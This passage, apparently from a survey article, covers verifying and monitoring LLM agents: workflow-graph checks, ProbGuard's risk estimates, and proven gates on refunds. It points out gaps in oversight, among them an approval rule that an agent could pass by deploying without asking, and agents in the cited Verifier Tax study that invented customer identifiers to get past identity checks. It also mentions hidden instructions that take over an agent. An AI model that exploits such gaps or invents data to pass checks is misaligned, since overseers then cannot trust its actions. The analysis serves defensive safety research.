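- Five workflows had structural defects. In one, an agent drafted replies to ordinary emails, but no edge led from the draft to the step that sends it.
- Ten had no human-approval step, although for some low-risk tasks this may be acceptable.
- The search found a missing review that ten random runs of the same workflow had not revealed.
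- The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes.

The team wrote the workflows and included typical defects on purpose, so the counts say nothing about how common such defects are in practice.

The team also wrote 15 rules about the order of events, one of which does not enforce what it was meant to. It is supposed to ensure that somebody approves each software deployment, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment, and the published automaton reports a violation only when a second deployment happens before an approval. An agent that deploys once and never asks for approval would pass, as would one that asks after deploying. The search that deletes human-approval nodes can check that approval comes before deployment, provided the developer marks deployment as a sensitive tool.

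The graph may also be wrong. For LangGraph, the extractor recognises human approval by the word "human" in a node's name, so it misses approval steps with other names and could presumably mistake an automated step with that word in its name for human approval. If the agent can change its graph while running, the proof no longer applies until someone checks the new graph.

### Estimating the risk from recorded runs

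For agents with neither a fixed graph nor tools with clear contracts, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses past behaviour to estimate the danger. A developer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. ProbGuard records runs of the agent and counts how often each combination of facts leads to another. In the paper's example, the stove was off with the robot in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases (17%).

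These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. A standard tool uses the chain to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, such as leaving the stove unattended for too long. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The table shows the results for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini.

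| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

With warnings, the agent kept most of its usefulness, but one run in seven was still unsafe. Halting nearly eliminated unsafe runs, mostly because it stopped the agent before it could finish its task.

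Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving simulator whose controller is not a language model. With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard flagged no safe runs and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a violation. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came with a threshold of 0.7, at which ProbGuard also flagged every safe run.

The probabilities have a statistical guarantee only with enough recorded runs. The team calculates that an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would require 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household tasks. The experiments used 30 per task or driving scenario. Even with enough runs, the guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that affects the next step. As with the sampling estimates for recurrent policies, behaviour that never occurred in the recorded runs may be missing or badly estimated.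 A warning also changes the prompt, so the agent may then behave differently from how it did in the recorded runs.

### What the recorded state leaves out

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of LLM agents. It lists Agentproof among 15 studies that check an agent before it runs, most of which need a finite workflow fixed in advance. ProbGuard is one of eight that work while the agent runs, and the only one of the 38 based on a probabilistic model. The review does not classify ToolGate.

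They consider specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated ordinary task descriptions into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A correct proof about a mistranslated rule gives false assurance, and this could happen with the deployment rule.

The most important properties may not be expressible over the recorded state. The refund gate can limit the total refunded, but it can't check whether a customer deserves the money or whether the agent lied to them. Xavier and colleagues do not check the meaning of a model's output. They also acknowledge that they wrote both the rules and the language for expressing them, so they were unlikely to propose rules that the language couldn't express.

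Even a simple-looking property can depend on facts that the gate can't confirm. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. The same language model, in a second role, checked each action against the rules. The checks intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. In many of the violations, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

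The checker was a language model, and after three attempts in one turn the program ran the last proposal even if the checker had rejected it, so this was not a test of a proven gate. But a proven gate would also accept an invented identifier if its precondition required only that the record contain an identifier. Sah and colleagues propose gates that accept only identifiers grounded in retrieved data.

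Although the guarantee is narrow, it holds whatever the model does. The refund limit still holds if hidden instructions in a customer's email take over the agent, or if the company switches to a new model. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so unlike the proofs for neural controllers, it doesn't have to be rerun after further training. It does require that every payment goes through the gate. If the agent can also run arbitrary code with access to the payment service, the transition system leaves out some of the agent's possible actions, and the proof no longer shows that the limit holds.

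The guarantee can also cover more if the gate records more facts from sources the model can't write to. Suppose the warehouse marks each order as returned when the goods arrive. The gate could then allow refunds only for returned orders, and only up to the price paid. The invariant "no order has been refunded beyond its price, and no unreturned order has been refunded" is inductive, as long as nobody can undo a return. It covers much of what makes a refund deserved, but the gate still can't detect whether the returned box was empty.
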